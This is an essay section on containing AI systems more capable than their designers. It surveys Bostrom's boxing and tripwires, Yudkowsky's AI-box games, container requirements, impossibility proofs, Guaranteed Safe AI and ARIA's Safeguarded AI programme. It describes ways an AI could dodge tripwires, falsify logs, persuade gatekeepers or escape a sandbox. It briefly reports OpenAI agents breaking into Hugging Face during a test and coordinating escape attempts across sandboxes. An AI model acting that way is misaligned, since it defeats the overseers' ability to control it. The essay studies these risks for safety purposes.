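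In the second version of its machine learning guidance, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to document how they chose their data and trained the model, and to show that the model performs as intended under defined operating conditions. The agency accepts that developers may not be able to explain the model fully. It suggests addressing the remaining risk by monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup, as in the Simplex architecture.

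These standards suit components with a fixed job, such as measuring an aircraft's distance from a centre line. Engineers can list the conditions in which such a component will operate and test it across them. Nobody can list all the conditions for an agent that has a command line and keeps receiving new requests, so its developers will find the standards easier to apply to the proxy, the virtual machine and the shutdown switch than to the agent.

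## Can limits hold a system more able than the people who set them?

The theorems about seL4 hold for any program, however capable, as long as their assumptions are true. But a system more able than its designers would be better than them at finding a false assumption, and it might cause harm in ways nobody had thought to forbid. Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about how to contain such a system years before AI agents existed.

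### Bostrom's four methods

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered machines that outperform the best human minds in practically every field. He divided the ways of controlling them into capability control and motivation selection, which means giving the system goals acceptable to people. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists his four methods of capability control as boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwiring.

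Boxing confines a system physically or restricts the information that passes in and out. Examples include sandboxes and the offline environment where OpenAI now trains its most advanced models.

Incentives give the system a reason to behave well, such as a reward that people control. The system might not expect people to notice that it had earned the reward, though, or to deliver it. This method has no close counterpart today. Developers use rewards in training, but those rewards change the model, whereas Bostrom meant a bargain with a system that already has its own goals.

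Stunting means running the system on worse hardware or giving it worse data. Developers do a mild form of this when they filter material on biological weapons out of a model's training data. They have less reason to build a system the more they stunt it.

Tripwires automatically shut a system down when it shows signs of becoming dangerous. OpenAI, for example, automatically stops research jobs that reach the internet. A tripwire has to go off before the damage is done, and a system that has learned where the tripwire is may be able to avoid it.

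Motivation selection also comes in four kinds. Designers could program ethical rules directly, teach the system to stay within modest limits, give it a procedure for finding better moral rules, or start from something already benign, such as a human brain, and extend it. Developers who train models to follow a long written description of good conduct combine the first two. Bostrom thought capability control could help only temporarily, because people would eventually want to let the system out to do something useful.

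### Useful answers as a way out

In the 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined what looks like the safest useful arrangement, an "oracle" that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous. If chemists ask it for a medicine and follow a recipe they don't fully understand, the oracle has affected the world through their actions.

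The philosopher David Chalmers had already pointed out that a box which leaked no information would be pointless, since nobody could learn anything from the system inside. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated the problem as a version of Lampson's confinement problem. One of his proposals was to limit the system's output to multiple-choice answers. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so twenty questions with four options each would let out at most 40 bits, about as much as five letters of ordinary text and too little for a hidden program or a persuasive plea. FIDES uses the same idea when it lets its isolated reader answer only "yes" or "no".

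But even a few bits of output can do harm if an important decision depends on them. If asked which of four reactor designs is the safest, the system could pick one with a flaw that only it had noticed. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) add in *The AGI Containment Problem* that limiting the system to multiple-choice answers would severely reduce its usefulness and make it much harder to develop.

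Wider output channels give a system more opportunity to manipulate the people who read the output. Babcock and his co-authors recall role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and talked other players into letting him out, although they stood to lose money by doing so. Others repeated the result. The players kept their conversations private, so the games show that some people can be persuaded, but not how many or how. Babcock and his co-authors infer that beyond some level of ability an untrusted system shouldn't hold conversations with people, and that at a higher level still even its logs need careful handling. A system doesn't need to persuade an inattentive gatekeeper. Claude Code's users approved almost every request, although it had no superhuman ability to persuade them.

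### A container for tests

Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without knowing its abilities or motives. This aim is narrower than containing a superintelligence forever, but it is still difficult because a test to find out whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

They illustrate this with an AI trained to get the highest score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold, $2^{31}-1$. If the surrounding test software stores scores in a larger format, a player could score even higher, but only by escaping the simulated console onto the computer running it. From there, the AI might discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores. Persistence and a badly chosen goal would be enough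 to lead it there, without any hostility to people. OpenAI's agents came close to this scenario when they broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a test.

A container for such tests has to meet six requirements:

| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | The AI reads deleted files left on a disk |
| Trustworthy logs and debugging tools | The AI shows researchers a false picture of its own computation |
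| Reliable checks | The AI removes a tripwire, or studies it closely enough to avoid it |
| Reproducible runs | Researchers can't repeat a suspicious act to find its cause |
| Secure reset | The AI alters software built into the hardware, and the change survives a wipe |
| Isolation between tests | Two experiments on the same hardware communicate |

Babcock and colleagues knew of no existing software that met all six requirements. They sorted containment methods by how much they burden developers, from "light" methods that take about as much effort as adopting a software library to "heavy" ones that severely restrict the system's usefulness or development. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for current research and that developers wouldn't accept more. OpenAI's offline training and extended monitoring would probably count as medium. The company accepted these measures after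 an accident, so developers will accept more than light containment, but perhaps not in time to prevent harm.

### A proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2021, relies on the halting problem: given a program and its input, will the program ever finish? Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. The new proof takes four steps:

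1. Assume that a program called Harm can always tell whether a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ with input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if $T$ finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Harm could therefore tell whether $T$ finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible in general, so Harm can't exist.

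Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. It requires only a machine that can run any program, such as an ordinary laptop. They acknowledge that nobody can prove in general that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. They may be right, but their doubt doesn't follow from the theorem.

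The step from this theorem to containment depends on a demanding definition. They call a system containable only if a control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. For a program $p$, this requires

$$\text{allow}(p) \Leftrightarrow \text{harmless}(p)$$

A safe boundary needs only half of that:

$$\text{allow}(p) \Rightarrow \text{harmless}(p)$$

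A containment system can block any program it can't prove harmless, so it never has to decide the hard cases. Often it doesn't need to predict what a program will do, either. A sandbox that withholds the harmful operation can let the program from step 2 run indefinitely. If $T$ finishes, the program's attempt at that operation fails. Schneider's monitors work this way.

The same theorem shows one drawback of this reply. Any checker that always gives an answer and never lets a harmful program through must wrongly refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly refused only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would make it a perfect checker, which the theorem shows can't exist.

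How much a cautious checker limits a system's usefulness depends on which harmless programs it refuses. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss methods that check only restricted kinds of program, because a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need the state of the world as input and couldn't accept such restrictions. This argument about usefulness is stronger than their argument about computability. People would want a superior system mainly for ideas they couldn't have had themselves, and a cautious checker is least likely to approve those. Relying on such a checker also assumes that designers can identify the harmful operation. In the proof, that operation is a labelled step in a program, but when a system gives advice, the harmful step may be a person following it.

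People can still settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. Alfonseca and colleagues use tiny programs called busy beavers to show how hard prediction can be. In 2016, there were about 40 programs with five internal states that no one had been able to prove would or would not run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. No one can yet settle some six-state programs, so this success is encouraging mainly for designers who can keep what they need to check small.

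### Systems made of bounded services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, questioned whether anyone needs to build a single superintelligent agent. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. To develop a drug, one service might suggest molecules, another predict side effects and a third plan the trials, with people deciding after each stage what to do next. Some services could help build better services. Together, the services might be able to do anything a superintelligent agent could, although none of them would pursue a long-term goal in the world.

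Dividing the work among separate services would avoid much of the dilemma about boxes, since each service's output would be narrow enough for people or other services to check. CaMeL has the same structure on a small scale, with a reader that can't use tools and a planner that can't see the text the reader processes.

The obvious objection is that companies that let an agent run a whole project will usually move faster than those whose staff decide each step, and developers now sell agents for this purpose. Services might also start to act together, though Drexler thought designers could prevent this by making them different enough. OpenAI's agents acted together in July, each from its own sandbox. But most of them ran on the same model, so the incident is stronger evidence for his warning about similar systems than against his proposal to make them different.

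### Guaranteed Safe AI

A later proposal by Drexler separated the work of specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed a similar division into a research programme. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers to warn of catastrophic risks. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

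- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

Every output needs the verifier's approval, so the AI never acts on the world directly. In one example, an AI screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the AI to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals. For each sequence, the AI has to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. In general, nobody has to understand how the AI works, as long as the verifier can show that the AI's output meets the specification.

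Proofs are unusually well suited to this purpose because people can use them without trusting their author. Finding a proof can take enormous skill, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it and will reject any invalid step, however clever its author is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science, so that it could do difficult verification work while knowing little about the outside world.

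The proof is only as good as the world model. If the model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that guarantees 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then renewing the approval. This helps only if, before each renewal, someone compares the world model with what has happened. Otherwise a hundred periods of ten steps carry the same risk as one of a thousand. They also want a monitor to watch for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over, as in the Simplex architecture.

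Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is weaker than the others, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that nobody can inspect, and because a verifier has to cover every route to harm, not just predict the one route an attacker needs.

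Human behaviour is especially hard to model. One proposal is to give the verifier a set of things people might do and require a proof that covers all of them. If that set included any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a self-driving car would be very safe but very slow.

Specifications raise a similar problem, because nobody has a precise definition of harm. A measurable substitute may match people's judgements in ordinary cases and fail once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety face this difficulty, that AI can help find gaps in a specification, and that some valuable tasks don't need a general definition of harm. Their examples include a login system that provably admits nobody without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. These examples are convincing, but they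 are close to the fixed jobs that engineers could already build guards for.

### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

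ARIA has since changed its plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the past year had been more able than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to train AI for the gatekeeper, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who replaced him as programme director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for that training into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

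ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the change. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than open access to a general chat model. That plan assumed developers might keep high-risk AI from general release, an assumption ARIA now considers false. This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because it can't protect anyone from a copy of the model that runs without it. British law doesn't yet solve this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists enforceable containment among the missing parts of regulation.

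ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It may produce better boundaries, since AI could make proofs like seL4's much cheaper, but it no longer tests whether a gatekeeper can hold a system more able than its makers. Ammann leaves open how aligned and reliable the AI must be for the new approach to work well, and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

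Dalrymple has become less hopeful about demonstrating reliability. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told *The Guardian* that the necessary science probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option is to control and mitigate the downsides.

### Whether high-reliability engineering carries over

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI safety researchers make a serious mistake by rejecting the practices of other engineering fields, and has called for hundreds of pages specifying what AI systems should do. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes replies from experience in both AI safety and engineering. He spent several years as a physicist working with engineers who built missile guidance systems and equipment for a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

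The engineers knew exactly what their spacecraft equipment had to do and what conditions it had to survive. They could explain from the properties of its parts why it would work. They compared that explanation with large amounts of test data, because a device that passes a test for reasons its designers didn't predict reveals a gap in their understanding. Careful procedures and staff who cared about them kept mistakes out of the finished product. The equipment worked the first time, although nobody could rehearse a flight near the Sun.

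Byrnes doesn't think anyone can specify in advance what an AGI that founds and runs a company should do. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. The AGI would be valuable because its owners couldn't write down what it should do. Yet Byrnes thinks specification-based methods will be indispensable, because people won't get a second try the first time such systems have the chance to take power irreversibly. He expects any workable specification to describe the system's motives rather than its actions, and admits he doesn't know how to write one.

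One possible answer is to set a boundary, which specifies only what the system must not do. Byrnes objects that a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If designers rely on the system to follow the spirit of the list, they might as well write "don't do bad things", since getting it to comply is the unsolved problem. Fail-safe defaults partly meet this objection, because an allowlist blocks actions the designers never considered. But a system doing a company founder's job needs to sign contracts, hire people and enter new markets, and an allowlist broad enough for that would permit a great deal of harm.

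A reader of the post replied that Leveson's methods require engineers to specify only the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that lead to them. This works for lightning, the reader's example, because a thunderstorm is easy to recognise. It would be harder to recognise the conditions under which a company run by an AGI was becoming dangerous.

Byrnes's argument is a much weaker objection to the boundary itself. A kernel or a proxy has a fixed job, so engineers can apply these methods to it even if they can't apply them to the AI inside. They could use such a boundary to study an AGI in relative safety, but they couldn't infer from the AGI's good behaviour inside how it would behave outside, with more power and in a world that it was changing. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. In his view, raising a system's abilities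 gradually wouldn't remove the problem, because a series of harmless small steps doesn't show that the next one is harmless.

### How near such systems are

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in October 2025 that current technology was a long way from AGI. They consider the focus on distant existential risks a distraction that amounts to letting the industry capture its regulators. They see a more urgent risk in systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025, used by people who want to do harm. If they are right, a boundary needs to hold a strong but not superhuman attacker for some years yet, and the methods already in use are the right ones to improve. Dalrymple, by contrast, thinks machines could do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people within five years, according to Mint.

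Neither forecast settles how long a given boundary will last. A model can be superhuman at finding software flaws long before it can run a company, and the first ability matters more for a sandbox. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the defence against an existential threat would lie outside the AI system, in something like "coordinated destructive resistance". People would then have to notice the threat and agree on a response while they could still carry it out. They also argue that humanity owes its power to cooperation, society and culture more than to intelligence. This is less reassuring if AI systems can cooperate too, and OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes within a week of the first failed attempt to get out.
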